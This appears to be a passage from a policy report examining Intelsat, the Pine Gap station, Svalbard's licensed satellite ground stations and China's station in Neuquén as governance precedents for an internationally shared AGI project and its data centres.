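The two-thirds rule is weaker than it looks, because companies can own shares but not vote. If companies bought the entire 23 percent, only 77 percent of the shares would carry votes. The United States, with 52 percent of the shares, would then have 67.5 percent of the votes, enough for two-thirds without any ally. The only remaining check would be the founders' separate vote, in which the United States would need five of the eight others. This assumes that shares without votes don't count toward the total, which the proposal leaves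 open and a treaty would have to settle.

Besides voting rules, the proposal includes safeguards meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once it had AGI. Half of the data centers would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. The project would encrypt the model weights and split them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Intelsat had less need of such safeguards, because a satellite network is of little use without the ground stations at the other end.

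### Military value and the spread of technology

Armed forces that used satellites built separate systems for secret traffic, which made the commercial system easier to share. Even so, American arms export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military programs. Forethought accepts that AGI would have far more military value than Intelsat, that the United States might be less willing to share it, and that sharing it might be legally difficult.

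One answer is to limit membership to the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share secrets. Another is to give later members less access than the founders get. AI might also help check that nobody uses the shared models for military purposes.

The 2026 proposal already goes beyond the Five Eyes, adding four countries because they provide essential parts of the chip supply chain. The project would have to trust them with more than they now receive. The hoped-for monitoring by AI would need tools that work against a government with a military reason to cheat.

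The spread of technology may be a harder problem. Members of Intelsat could use inventions from its contracts without paying royalties. If an AI project shared its discoveries and model weights as freely, each new member would add another place they could leak from, and a leak could not be reversed. Preventing leaks may be so difficult that the project would not be worthwhile, despite its benefits.

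Defenders of a jointly owned AI project reply that it could share less by splitting the model weights into encrypted pieces held by different members, and that it could impose strict security on its contractors. They argue that members would also have less reason to build rival systems or release them openly. Some spread of the technology might be good, because it would keep one country or company from gaining too much power.

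Intelsat provides some support for selective sharing. Members shared the satellite technology, but the rule on inventions excluded everything to do with rockets, which can also carry nuclear warheads. This let the United States keep the most dangerous technology to itself. But access to technology was one of the main reasons the European allies joined, and a project that withheld its most valuable results would have less to offer them.

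### The American lead

Intelsat's quick start depended heavily on the American lead. The Europeans accepted a 61 percent US share because they couldn't build a rival system. Both sides expected the gap to narrow, which made a temporary agreement attractive. The Europeans could accept poor terms for a few years and bargain again when they were stronger, while the Americans could make the early choices that mattered most to them, such as the type of satellite. Forethought reports that US negotiators tried to make the temporary period as long as possible for this reason.

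The expectation was right. According to the CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program*, companies outside the United States, mostly in Western Europe, got none of the work on Intelsat's first generation of satellites, 3 percent on the second, 6 percent on the third and between 28 and 37 percent on the fourth.

Despite their lead, the Americans shared control because they needed foreign ground stations and other countries' votes to reserve radio frequencies for satellites. The bargain held because each side had something the other lacked. It also outlasted the American majority. Intelsat remained dominant for years after the 1973 agreement, partly because the United States still controlled launches and sent American traffic through it.

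Partners in an AI project might instead expect the leading country to pull further ahead, because AI could speed up AI research. A promise to renegotiate in a few years would then be worth little to them. Forethought notes that the United States would also have less reason to give up control later if its lead were growing. Forethought's draft treaty would require permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Five years after AGI could be too late if the partners had already lost their bargaining power.

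The allies have one advantage they lacked in 1964. The United States needs advanced chips from Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands, whereas its satellite program did not depend on foreign technology. Partners who control these supplies could insist on a real share of control from the beginning, though Forethought expects more equal bargaining to take longer.

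## Pine Gap, a ground station run by two governments

Pine Gap is a satellite ground station near Alice Springs, in central Australia, that the Australian and US governments run together. Intelsat's members each kept control of their own ground stations, but at Pine Gap, Americans and Australians work in the same rooms, on equipment that the United States mostly owns. This arrangement is a useful precedent for a data center that one state hosts and a stronger state equips.

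Pine Gap controls satellites that stay above fixed points on the equator and listen for radio signals. Desmond Ball, an Australian academic and leading authority on the station, described their targets to the Australian Parliament's Joint Standing Committee on Treaties. He listed the data that missiles transmit in flight, signals from large radars, traffic to and from other satellites, and microwave emissions from the ground, including long-distance telephone calls (*An Agreement to extend the period of operation*, 1999).

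### What the treaty settled

The two governments signed the treaty on December 9, 1966. *CIA Overthrows Australia*, an internet forum thread by Nommos Prime (Dogon), reproduced all thirteen articles. The stated purpose was "general defence research in the space field", with no mention of intelligence. The treaty named the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, as the American partner, but Australian defense officials negotiated the original implementing agreement with the CIA, according to *Australia’s participation in the Pine Gap enterprise* (Ball, Robinson and Tanter, 2016).

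Australia provided the land at its own expense and kept ownership, while the United States received rights of access and joint use. The United States kept title to the property it brought in, paid no customs duty or sales tax on it, and could remove it at any time without paying export duties. The treaty set no rent and no formula for sharing the running costs. Australian authorities controlled who could enter the site, and the two defense agencies arranged security inside it. The governments also promised to share the information the research produced.

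The treaty specified how to fly the two flags but not how to decide what the satellites should listen to. Ball told the committee that a classified agreement sets the procedure for choosing targets. It also covers the powers of the senior Australian, who receives the intelligence, and which visitors may enter which section.

Either government could end the treaty after the first ten years by giving notice. Three later exchanges of notes extended it.

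| Signed | Earliest date the treaty could end | Notice required |
|---|---|---|
| December 1966 | December 1976 | One year |
| October 1977 | October 1987 | One year |
| November 1988 | November 1998 | Three years |
| June 1998 | November 2008 | Three years |

The United States requested the 1977 extension. Prime Minister Malcolm Fraser told Parliament that he accepted it to give the United States "security of tenure" for its investment (Fraser 1977, *Statement in the House*). The notes that extended the agreement also replaced ARPA with the US Department of Defense.

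In *Parliamentary Statement by the Prime Minister on the Joint Defence Facilities*, Hawke (1988) said publicly that Pine Gap's function was to collect intelligence, 22 years after the treaty had called it a research facility. Under the 1988 changes, the station's American chief gained an Australian deputy, who shared responsibility for managing the station and took charge of its physical security. Only a handful of Australian officials had worked on the central operations in the 1970s and early 1980s, but Hawke expected Australians to make up about 30 percent of the staff in those operations within two or three years.

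Hawke called the old one-year notice period unsatisfactory, partly because Australia benefited from long-term access to the station. The new three-year period also weakened Australia's main source of leverage. An Australian parliament lasts at most three years, so a government that gave notice on its first day would probably face an election before the station closed, and its successor could reverse the decision. Under the 1998 terms, the treaty continues until either government gives notice. Notice given in December 2026 would take effect in December 2029.

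### Full knowledge and concurrence

Australian ministers describe their say over the station as "full knowledge and concurrence". As defense minister, Marles (2023) defined both terms for Parliament in *Securing Australia's Sovereignty*. Full knowledge means Australia understands in detail any foreign capability or activity on its territory. Concurrence means Australia approves the presence of a capability or function in support of goals both governments have agreed on.

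This consent covers the purpose of the work, but not necessarily each task. Marles said that the United States consults Australia about any new purpose and significant changes to an existing one. Stephen Smith, an earlier defense minister, told Parliament in June 2013 that the formula "does not mean that Australia approves every activity or tasking undertaken" (quoted in World Socialist Web Site, 2013).

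The department's briefing notes for ministers, released with the Australian Department of Defence's *Australia’s Unmanned Aerial Systems Policy* (2014), more broadly describe a right "to know and approve or deny the activities" that foreign governments propose. Because an "activity" could be a whole program or a single night's surveillance, a listener could easily take the notes to mean that Australia can veto single operations, a power that Smith and Marles both disclaimed.

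By 2016, according to Ball and his co-authors, Australians at Pine Gap served as deputy chief of the facility, deputy chief of operations and chief of intelligence operations, and as mission directors and team leaders in the operations room. They could go everywhere except the US National Cryptographic Room. Australian officials thought this made Pine Gap much more genuinely joint than its sister station in Britain, RAF Menwith Hill.

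Marles also told Parliament that half of the station's personnel are Australian, but that share is a poor measure of influence. Of about 420 Australians there in June 2008, Ball and colleagues counted about 320 contractor employees, 50 police officers who guarded the site, and only about 50 government staff working in operations.

Australians at Pine Gap see the targets being chosen. Since 1980 an Australian has chaired the Joint Reconnaissance Schedule Committee, which met every morning to decide where the satellites' antennas would listen for the next 24 hours. But most requests come from the United States and reflect its priorities. The chair can help decide which requests go first, and presumably notices anything unusual, but does not control what the Americans ask for.

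Critics and ministers therefore disagree less about access than about control. Ball and his co-authors accept that Australian access is essentially complete. Ball told the treaties committee in 1999 that he saw no alternative to having the station, because nothing else could collect the same intelligence. Richard Tanter, one of the co-authors, is more hostile. In *The North West Cape cluster of high technology defence facilities*, he describes the cooperation between the two countries as fundamentally asymmetrical and refers to degrees of "jointness". In the Australian Book Review's summary, his case against Pine Gap is that the United States built it, pays for it and commands it, but Ball and his co-authors list an Australian contribution to the running costs.

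Australia's official claim to "full knowledge" of American activities on its soil is strongest where Australians are present. In February 2023 an interviewer asked Marles how Australia could make that claim about visiting American bombers when Washington will not say whether they carry nuclear weapons. Marles replied that Australia understands the objectives, and that the formula is "not about the specifics of any given task" (Australian Department of Defence, *Greg Jennett, ABC News24, Afternoon Briefing*, 2023). Australians at Pine Gap can learn many of the specifics, even though their consent does not depend on them, but Australia knows much less about a visiting bomber.

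### The Whitlam government and the 1975 deadline

Hawke's government usually gets credit for the policy of full knowledge and concurrence, but The Strategist's *The US–Australian joint facilities and the invention of General Knowledge* (2013) disputes that it began there. Gough Whitlam's Labor government had already tried to increase Australia's say after winning power in December 1972. According to one account, the United States agreed to inform Australia of every operation at the bases and to seek its assent.

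Dennis Argall, who took part in the talks between December 1972 and February 1973, says this is not quite right. An Australian right of control was legally awkward because another American base, at North West Cape, could send commands to submarines armed with nuclear missiles. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids states without nuclear weapons from accepting control over them. Argall (2017) writes in *Pine Gap and national strategic independence* that the two defense ministers later settled on consultation about strategic policy instead. He found no mention of this agreement in the American record of their meeting. Argall was recalling events from more than forty years earlier, but he was well placed to know what the Australians thought they had won.

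In April 1974 Whitlam told Parliament that he would honor the existing agreements on foreign bases but did not favor extending them. Australia could first give notice to end the Pine Gap treaty on December 9, 1975, and the treaty would then have stayed in force for at least another year. *The Dismissal, the role of the CIA, MI6 and Austral Americans*, on the website Pearls and Irritations, wrongly says that the lease was due to expire that month. The governor-general dismissed Whitlam on November 11, four weeks before Australia could have given notice. The timing helps explain why some Australians suspect that the CIA was involved, but it doesn't show that it was.

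Pearls and Irritations also says that Arthur Tange, the head of the Defence Department, never told Whitlam that the CIA ran the station. If so, the prime minister did not know something that some Australian officials had known from the beginning, as Ball and colleagues' account of the CIA negotiations shows. A formula about what a government knows does little for elected leaders if the officials who know don't tell them.

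### What Parliament could see

Members of Parliament had the same problem in 1998, when the treaties committee had to advise on the latest extension. The committee asked to visit Pine Gap, and two successive defense ministers refused. In March 1999 officials briefed the committee privately, but the briefings contained nothing classified and less information than the committee could find in a public library.

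A US House committee visited the station twice in 1997. Australia's foreign minister, Alexander Downer, explained that members of Congress directly oversee the US Defense Department, while Australia's constitutional arrangements differ. His explanation did not convince the Australian parliament's treaties committee. In Australia, the cabinet's national security committee and a few opposition leaders received full briefings.

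The treaties committee asked for a classified briefing, a site visit and a copy of the classified agreement. It still found no reason to object to the station. Four members dissented and wanted the government to postpone the extension until Parliament had better information. The extension took effect in August 2000, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Bibliography*.

Secrecy also covers decisions about new functions. In September 1997 a cabinet committee allowed a relay station for American early-warning satellites to move into Pine Gap, which is good evidence that Australian ministers do decide on new functions. But the cabinet papers that the National Archives published in 2019 were heavily redacted (Tanter 2019, *Hiding from the Light*), so outsiders could not properly judge the terms.

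Ball argued that much of this secrecy was unnecessary because anyone who understands antennas can work out what a satellite with a 300-foot dish can pick up. He accepted that governments should keep targets and technical methods secret. Paul Dibb, who had overseen the station as a senior defense official, preferred tighter secrecy but acknowledged that it reduced public accountability.

### Drones, Iran and responsibility

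The station's role in war has made the difference between its purpose and its tasks more important. In 2017 journalists published documents leaked by the former US intelligence contractor Edward Snowden. Tanter said they confirmed that Pine Gap helps locate mobile phones from the Pacific to the edge of Africa, according to Scoop's *Target Finding for the Empire*. Armed forces can use a phone's location to find and strike a person.

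From 2014 to 2017, the defense department prepared ministers for questions about drone strikes. It suggested they say that Australia knew of and concurred in all activities at Pine Gap, that all of these activities complied with Australian law, and that the government did not comment on intelligence. In November 2016, Senator Lee Rhiannon asked whether hosting the station could make Australia complicit in illegal killings. The attorney-general replied that the government was confident its cooperation met its obligations under international law, and declined to discuss any legal advice.

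The official formula makes that refusal harder to sustain, because a host with full knowledge can't plead ignorance and has to defend what it allows. Ball and his co-authors similarly say that wider participation brings some responsibility for the consequences.

The same questions returned in June 2025, when the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese supported the strikes, but Foreign Minister Penny Wong would not say whether Pine Gap had played a part, according to The Guardian's *PM backs Iran strikes*. Declassified Australia's *The Myth of a ‘Joint’ Pine Gap*, published in July 2026, dismissed full knowledge and concurrence as "a fudge" to reassure the public. That seems too harsh about Australia's knowledge, since Australians work in so many of the facility's rooms. It seems fairer about concurrence, which ministers concede does not extend to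 every task.

### What staff see that inspectors miss

A host can also inspect a station from time to time, as Norway does on Svalbard. Counting antennas would reveal little at Pine Gap, because a listening satellite can change targets with no visible change on the ground. An inspector who wanted to know last month's targets would have to trust the operator's logs. Australians in the operations room see the work as it happens, and an operator can prepare for an inspection much more easily than it can mislead colleagues on every shift for years.

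Permanent staff also learn how the system works by running it, so they are more likely than visitors to recognize a new use of it. Hawke gave the growing skills of Australians as one reason for the 1988 changes. Having permanent staff gives the host a share of the benefits too, because the intelligence reaches Australian agencies.

The arrangement has weaknesses. Staff whose careers depend on the partnership may be slower than an outside inspector to report a problem, and secrecy rules limit whom they can tell. The Americans could also use the one room closed to Australians to handle anything they did not want them to see.

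Host-state engineers who helped run a data center's job scheduler would know who was using the chips and could spot a sudden change in the pattern of work. But watching the scheduler would not tell them what a job was for or entitle them to stop it. At Pine Gap, the classified agreement sets out what the Australian deputy and the scheduling committee can refuse, so the public can't tell whether Australia can block the activities it sees from inside the station.

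## Svalbard, where a treaty limits what ground stations may do

On Svalbard, a group of Norwegian islands about halfway between the mainland and the North Pole, a treaty forbids warlike use of the territory, and Norway bars ground stations from working with military satellites. The Norwegian Communications Authority, Nkom, enforces the ban through licenses, antenna records and visits. Unlike Australia at Pine Gap, which collects military intelligence, Nkom doesn't post its own people inside the stations.

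Satellite owners use Svalbard because an antenna this close to the pole can reach a typical polar satellite on every orbit, and few other places so far north have an airport, a town and a fast data connection. The largest station, SvalSat, is on a plateau above Longyearbyen, the main town. Kongsberg Satellite Services (KSAT) runs it along with TrollSat, a station in Antarctica. Together they can collect a satellite's data every 50 minutes, according to Kongsberg, the Norwegian defense company that owns half of KSAT.

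The Norwegian state owns the other half of KSAT through Space Norway, and it also owns about half of Kongsberg, so it profits from the station it polices. KSAT put up its hundredth Svalbard antenna in 2021, and the local council's *Delplan for utvidelse av område for Svalsat på Platåberget* (Longyearbyen lokalstyre, 2023) would enlarge the site from 1.7 to 3.0 square kilometers. In February 2026, the council's administration recommended adopting the plan (Longyearbyen lokalstyre, *Sluttbehandling av D51*, 2026).

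### What the treaty grants and forbids

Before the First World War no state governed Svalbard, and companies from several countries mined coal there. The Svalbard Treaty, which nine powers and their dominions signed in Paris in February 1920, gave Norway full sovereignty with conditions. Article 3 allows citizens of every member state to enter the islands and carry on maritime, industrial, mining and commercial work on equal terms. Article 9 bars Norway from building fortifications and from building or allowing naval bases, and the islands "may never be used for warlike purposes". The members now include the United States, Russia and China.

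Foreigners on Svalbard have to obey local laws that treat everyone alike, unlike the Americans on Yap. Norway can therefore require a license and inspect the license holder.

Article 4 of the treaty gives landowners a right to set up wireless telegraph stations for their private business, but its drafters had ships and mining camps in mind. Lawyers can disagree about whether that clause, or the treaty's clause on commercial work, covers an antenna used to send commands to a satellite.

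The treaty doesn't define "warlike" or appoint anyone to decide what counts. Norway reads Article 9 narrowly, as a ban on bases, fortifications and acts of war, and sends its own coast guard and naval ships to the islands. Its antenna rules go further than that reading requires, because they exclude military satellites even in peacetime. Nkom explains in its latest inspection report, *Tilsyn med satellittjordstasjoner på Svalbard og i Antarktis* (2026), that Norway wants to promote peaceful uses and avoid any doubt that it complies with Article 9.

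### Licenses, bans and records

The current rules date from 2017. They replaced a 1999 regulation that covered both Svalbard and the mainland, according to the Norwegian government's consultation paper on the change, *Utkast til to forskrifter om etablering, drift og bruk av jordstasjon*. On the mainland, anyone may receive a satellite's signal without a license, according to Nkom's *Satellite communication*. On Svalbard, even receiving requires a license, because downloaded images can be more useful to an army than the commands sent up to the satellite.

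Nkom's *Regulation concerning satellite earth stations on Svalbard* (2017) requires a license for the station and a separate license for each satellite it communicates with. The station application must name the operator if that is someone other than the applicant. Before granting either license, Nkom asks the justice and foreign ministries for their views. The holder must report changes of ownership and can't transfer or lease the license without Nkom's consent.

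The rules exempt ordinary television dishes and satellite broadband terminals from licensing. They also let a licensed station help a civilian satellite through its launch phase and help any satellite, even a military one, in an emergency. In both cases the station must tell Nkom immediately, and in an emergency it may not download data from the satellite's instruments.

The operator of a movable antenna must log every satellite pass in which it sends or receives data, and store the commands that steered the antenna. It must keep these records at the station for at least two years and provide copies on request. Once a year it must document that it has obeyed the ban on military use. Inspectors have a right to unimpeded access, and Nkom can let qualified researchers visit under escort.

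Nkom can fine a station, revoke its license or close it, and the governor of Svalbard can seal the equipment. Violating the ban on military use is also an offense under the Svalbard Act. These powers are much stronger than anything in the Yap convention, but Norway, as host, holds all of them. A foreign satellite owner that disagrees with Nkom can only appeal to a Norwegian ministry or ask its own government to complain.

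In January 2025 a new electronic communications act replaced the 2003 law on which much of the 2017 Svalbard regulation rested. Nkom was still applying the regulation in March 2026. The new act also requires commercial data centers in Norway to register with Nkom, so the same authority now deals with both data centers and ground stations. The changes in those two years were mostly in enforcement and one disputed set of licenses.

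### Checking where an antenna pointed

An antenna tracking a polar satellite must follow a path that depends on the satellite's orbit, so Nkom can use orbital data to check the operators' records. The stations send in their steering data every day, and Nkom's software uses orbital data that the US military publishes to calculate where the satellite was in the sky, as seen from the station. It then checks whether the satellite was above the horizon at the recorded time and whether the antenna was pointing at it.

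An operator that logged a weather satellite while tracking a spy satellite would therefore have to forge steering data to match the weather satellite's path. It could do so, because the operator also supplies the steering data and Nkom describes no independent measurement of the signals. The check makes lying harder, so Nkom describes it as showing that a contact was probable.

Inspectors can't use steering data to check antennas that never move. Russia's state satellite company has two such antennas in Barentsburg, a Russian mining town on Svalbard, which carry telephone calls and data through a satellite that stays fixed above the equator. Inspectors examine these antennas and the indoor equipment instead. Nkom also gives notice before it visits. It announced its October 2025 round on October 2 and arrived on October 21. Nkom's *Tilsyn med satellittjordstasjoner på Svalbard og i Antarktis*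 (2020) records that it checked most stations remotely during the pandemic. Remote checks work much better for moving antennas than for fixed ones.

In October 2025, Nkom and the governor's staff inspected six stations on Svalbard, including two Russian ones and one run by German and French institutes. Five had no violations, but SvalSat had used antennas for three contacts with unlicensed satellites. An electronic inspection of TrollSat in November found four more such contacts. In earlier rounds, Nkom noted irregularities in some antenna logs in September 2024, reported no violations in March 2025, and found two at SvalSat in September 2025.

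Nkom found the latest violations by comparing KSAT's own lists of passes with its licenses, and the steering data matched the lists. KSAT had recorded the contacts honestly, so the episode shows that the system catches careless violations, but nobody knows how well it would catch an operator that tried to deceive Nkom.

On April 16, 2026, Nkom threatened to fine KSAT over contacts with five satellites, the second such case in five months, according to Defence24's *NATO defence contractor will service Chinese military satellites*. The notice proposed a fine of 1.5 million kroner (roughly $150,000) and gave KSAT three weeks to respond before a final decision, according to the summary in Distill Intelligence's *Latest Nkom News & Updates*. The fine is small for a company that handles more than a million satellite contacts a year. Losing its license would harm KSAT far more, but it would also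 cut off weather agencies and other customers who had done nothing wrong.

### Civilian satellites with military customers

The regulation bans stations from communicating with a satellite that performs functions "specifically for military purposes", and from downloading data that only military users receive or whose purpose is "primarily" military. The English text is an unofficial translation, and the binding Norwegian phrase, *i all hovedsak*, is closer to "almost entirely" than to "primarily".

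Many satellites fall under neither ban. Suppose a company photographs the Earth and sells 60 percent of its pictures to farmers, insurers and mapmakers and 40 percent to an army. Its satellite isn't specifically military, and the data aren't almost entirely for military use, so KSAT could get a license. The army could then use a picture received on Svalbard to choose a target. The regulation also doesn't explain whether to measure the military share by number of pictures, revenue or importance.

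Bård Wormdal, a Norwegian journalist at the public broadcaster NRK, made this problem widely known with his 2011 book *Satellittkrigen* ("The Satellite War"). He argued that armed forces were using data from SvalSat and TrollSat in war, and that this was hard to reconcile with Norway's treaty obligations. The authorities maintained that the satellites were civilian and licensed. Both can be right, because Wormdal was asking where the data ended up, while Nkom's licenses depend mainly on the satellite's purpose. The 2017 rules still allow mixed use.

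Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, is an even harder case. It is under civilian control and has ground equipment on Svalbard, but one of its signals is encrypted, and governments can let their armed forces use it. A station that helps keep the satellites accurate helps every user at once, so records on Svalbard could not show whether a receiver in another country was guiding an ambulance or a missile.

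In 2022 Nkom rejected American and Turkish applications to use SvalSat, according to Chacko's *Amid hidden militarization charges, Norway rejects Svalbard satellite station's military use*. Sputnik's *US, Turkish Satellites Denied Access to Norway's Svalbard Station Over Military Purposes* (2022) reported that Nkom had told NRK the US Air Force was funding the American satellite. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in stories about militarization, but this story shows Norway refusing its closest ally.

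By contrast, KSAT received permission to serve 42 satellites belonging to the Chinese company Chang Guang Satellite Technology, Defence24 reported in 2026. A provincial government and a state research institute that works for China's military founded the company, and the US Treasury has sanctioned it since December 2023 for supplying Russia's arms industry. John Strand, a Danish telecommunications consultant, called it absurd even to apply. Defence24's headline refers to "Chinese military satellites", but the article shows only that the company has close military ties.

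It is hard to see why Air Force money would disqualify one satellite while a defense institute's role did not disqualify 42 others. The reason may be that Nkom's tests concern a satellite's function and the use of its data, so a company that sells images to many customers can pass them whoever founded it. The treaty also makes it awkward for Norway to refuse a company for being Chinese. A host that has promised equal treatment needs evidence of how satellite data is used, which Nkom mostly lacks.

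Russia has made the opposite complaint. The Soviet Union objected to a European satellite station on Svalbard in the 1960s. In March 2025 the Russian foreign ministry summoned Norway's ambassador and accused Norway of drawing the islands into NATO's military planning, including through installations with both civilian and military uses. Norway denied any violation. Russia has its own reasons to complain, since Norwegian military intelligence expects it to seek a larger presence on the islands, according to AFP's *Norway says Russia, China seek to up presence on Svalbard* (2026).

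Norway's best answer to the complaint is its published inspection reports, because Nkom holds Russian, German, French and Norwegian stations to the same rules and names the Norwegian company that broke them. But this answers only part of the complaint. Nkom can show which satellite an antenna followed, when and for how long, but the records it checks don't include the content of the transmissions, which the regulation requires stations to protect from outsiders and which customers can encrypt.

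KSAT then sends the data by fiber to cloud services or directly to customers, according to Kongsberg's *KSAT has installed antenna number 100 at Svalbard Ground Station*. Any military use happens in another country. Nkom may demand any other information it needs for supervision, but KSAT can pass on only what its customers tell it. To learn more, Norway would have to audit the customers, most of whom are outside its jurisdiction. The host of a data center would have the same difficulty with results that a foreign user takes home.

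### The cables to the mainland

SvalSat depends on two undersea cables, each more than 1,300 kilometers long, that have connected Longyearbyen with the Norwegian mainland since 2004. Before that, it sent its data out over expensive satellite links. Two US agencies made the cables affordable by committing to pay for capacity for years. One was NASA, and the other was the office then developing a new generation of weather satellites for both civilian forecasters and the US military. Space Norway now owns the cables, which also provide the islanders with telephone and internet service.

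A partly military American program helped pay to connect a station that isn't allowed to serve military satellites. This didn't break Norway's rules, which apply to antennas, not to cables. But it gave the United States a stake in SvalSat that Nkom's inspections don't cover, and made it easier for critics to doubt that the station was purely civilian.

On January 7, 2022, one of the two cables failed because of a fault in its power supply. The fault was between 130 and 230 kilometers from Longyearbyen, where the seabed drops steeply toward the Greenland Sea. The other cable carried the traffic, so customers still received their data. Until Space Norway restored the damaged cable, a fault in the other one could have left the archipelago dependent on satellite links with a small fraction of the capacity.

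Norwegian police concluded that human activity had probably damaged the cable but dropped the case for lack of evidence. NRK later used ship-tracking data to show that a Russian trawler had crossed the cable repeatedly around the time it failed. Fishing boats damage cables by accident every year, so the tracks don't prove sabotage. The damage was far outside Norway's territorial waters. Norway can seal an antenna on the plateau, but it has much less power over foreign ships crossing the cable that the antenna depends on.

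Space Norway is adding a third cable, Arctic Way, which will run via Jan Mayen, a Norwegian island in the North Atlantic. In October 2026, Space Norway hired the American company Ciena to supply the optical equipment for it and to extend the life of the two old cables (Edvardsen, 2026, *To Upgrade Existing Subsea Fibre Cables to Svalbard*). A third cable will make a single break less dangerous, but all three will still come ashore on the same island.

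## China's ground stations abroad

Norway can inspect the antennas on Svalbard because it kept that power when it let foreign operators in. China has obtained antennas abroad in three ways, and each left the host with different powers. It built its own station in Argentina under a 50-year agreement. Until 2003, it ran a smaller one on Tarawa, the main atoll of the Pacific state of Kiribati. It also rented antennas in Sweden, Chile and Australia from a Swedish company.

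China needs foreign sites because Earth's rotation puts a probe near the Moon or Mars out of sight of Chinese territory for hours every day. Tracking ships can cover some of those hours, but none carries a dish as large as the 35-meter one China wanted for distant probes. The Argentine province of Neuquén, in northern Patagonia, is roughly on the other side of the world from China.

### The Neuquén agreement

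The two governments signed the agreement in Buenos Aires on April 23, 2014. *Orden del Día Nº 1751* (2015), a paper of the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, the lower house of Congress, contains the full text and the objections of lawmakers who opposed it. China builds the station to support its deep-space missions, and China Satellite Launch and Tracking Control General (CLTC), an agency of the Chinese armed forces, operates it. The province lent 200 hectares to Argentina's space agency, CONAE, free of charge for 50 years.

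Argentina collects no customs duty, value-added tax or other national tax on what China imports or buys for the station. According to one of the dissenting reports, officials said that CONAE had offered to arrange the exemption because Chile was also competing to host the station.

In Article 3, Argentina promises not to interfere with or interrupt the station's "normal activities". If it has to make a decision that might do so, it must warn China in advance and look for alternatives that leave the activities largely unaffected. The agreement doesn't define "normal", and one group of opponents asked how Argentina could verify that the activities were normal if it couldn't interfere.

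The same article obliges China to obey Argentine national and provincial law, and Article 5 preserves Argentina's power to enforce its labor and safety rules at the station. R. Evan Ellis, a professor at the US Army War College, overlooks this in *China – Argentina Space Engagement* (2024), a critical account of the deal. He writes that Chinese labor law governs the station and that the agreement sets no purpose for it. In the published text, only the pay of Chinese employees follows Chinese law, and Article 1 names deep-space exploration as the purpose. Ellis is right that the agreement does not provide for permanent Argentine supervisors or technical oversight.

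To end the agreement early, a government must prove just cause, such as a breach of an essential term that defeats the purpose of the deal, and give five years' written notice. All disputes, including those over whether the cause is proven, go to diplomats rather than a court or arbitrator. Notice given in December 2026 would take effect in December 2031. An Argentine president serves four years, so the decision would also need the next administration's support. By contrast, Australia can leave the Pine Gap treaty with three years' notice and without giving a reason.

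Under Article 6, Argentina accepts no responsibility for what China does at the station, and China must cover any claims by third parties. Opponents replied that a clause between two governments can't bind a third. Ellis makes the same point using the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which he reads as making Argentina responsible for space activities under its jurisdiction. China could pay Argentina's costs after a dispute with the United States, but it couldn't stop the United States from holding Argentina responsible.

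Construction of the station had begun by August 2014, four months before the Senate voted on the agreement. The lower house approved it in February 2015, and it became Law 27,123. The government had not sent Congress two 2012 agreements between CLTC, CONAE and the province that set the working conditions at the station. Officials conceded that construction was under way and that they needed Congress only for the tax and immigration benefits. Lawmakers could have used their vote to get better terms, but by then a refusal would have meant a fight over a half-built station.

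### Argentina's share of antenna time

Argentina's main benefit is time on the big antenna. The preamble to the 2014 agreement gives CONAE at least 10 percent of that time for its own projects, but none of the eight articles repeats the promise. According to the dissent by the lawmaker Margarita Stolbizer, the 2012 agreements require CONAE to ask three months in advance, avoid disturbing CLTC's support for CLTC missions, and pay its own costs. The 2012 agreements also reserve a workspace at the station for CONAE and provincial staff.

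Ellis and El Cronista's *Los secretos en torno a la base china en Argentina* both put Argentina's actual allowance at 1 hour and 40 minutes a day. That is just under 7 percent of the day, while 10 percent would be 2 hours and 24 minutes. Neither figure shows how much of the allowance Argentina has used.

There is little public evidence that countries other than China use the station. The Chinese embassy said in 2024 that Chinese and Argentine scientists had access to it, and that it also worked with agencies and companies from several other countries, according to El Heraldo's *La Embajada China salió a defender el uso de la estación*, but having access doesn't show that they used it. When an earlier Argentine government described the station's achievements to the Senate, it named the Chinese missions Chang'e 4, which landed on the far side of the Moon in 2019, and Chang'e 5, which brought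 back lunar samples in 2020 (El Cronista's *Base espacial de China en Patagonia*).

Even full use of its allotted time would have given Argentina little oversight. During its slot, CONAE chooses where the dish points and receives the data. It learns something about how well the equipment works, but not what the Chinese operators do with the remaining time. CLTC also knows of each request three months ahead, so Argentina can't use a session as a surprise check.

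The reserved time may even have weakened oversight. Argentine experts told Ellis that their government hesitated to press the Chinese operators too hard or too publicly because it feared they would obstruct its use of the little time it had. A host that accepts reserved computing time in a foreign data center could become similarly hesitant for fear of losing that time, while being unable to see the other users' work.

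### The pledge of peaceful use

In February 2015 four Argentine opposition lawmakers asked their government to negotiate an addendum forbidding any military use of China's ground station in Neuquén. Their side's candidate, Mauricio Macri, won the presidency that year. He had the contract reviewed and kept it. In September 2016 the two countries' foreign ministers signed a protocol in Hangzhou that commits both countries to use the station "exclusively for peaceful purposes", according to the Argentine Foreign Ministry's *Argentina and China reaffirm peaceful use of Space Facility in Neuquén* (2016).

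This promise is weaker than a promise of civilian use, though people often describe it as one. Many governments, including the United States, read "peaceful" in space law as "not aggressive", which allows an army to run spy satellites. A promise of purely civilian use would also have been awkward for an operator that belonged to the armed forces. The lawmakers had asked for a ban on military applications, and Norway enforces such a ban on Svalbard through licenses and antenna records. Argentina instead got a promise that relies on a disputed term, and Ellis doubts that the country could fully verify or enforce it.

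### The visit of April 2024

President Javier Milei, who took office in December 2023, was much closer to Washington than his predecessor. General Laura Richardson, head of the US military command for Latin America, visited Argentina in early April 2024. US officials had raised concerns about military use of the Chinese station in Neuquén, and Milei's government suspected irregularities in the contracts that authorized it, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Argentina's government considers inspection of Chinese space station in Neuquén* (2024).

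The government announced an inspection, then a scientific inspection, then a "scientific visit", and Milei finally promised an audit (Noticias del 6's *El gobierno enviará científicos de la Conae a la base espacial*). Meanwhile, the Chinese ambassador met the foreign minister, Diana Mondino, and the embassy said both had agreed to deny that the station was a military base.

Agenda Malvinas, an Argentine news site, reported that under the contract the visit couldn't count as an inspection. The 2014 text doesn't say this, so the limit must come from the 2012 agreements or from a cautious reading of the non-interference clause. The government also had reason to be cautious because it didn't want a quarrel with China. Argentina had an $18 billion currency swap with China, which a previous government had used to help pay the International Monetary Fund.

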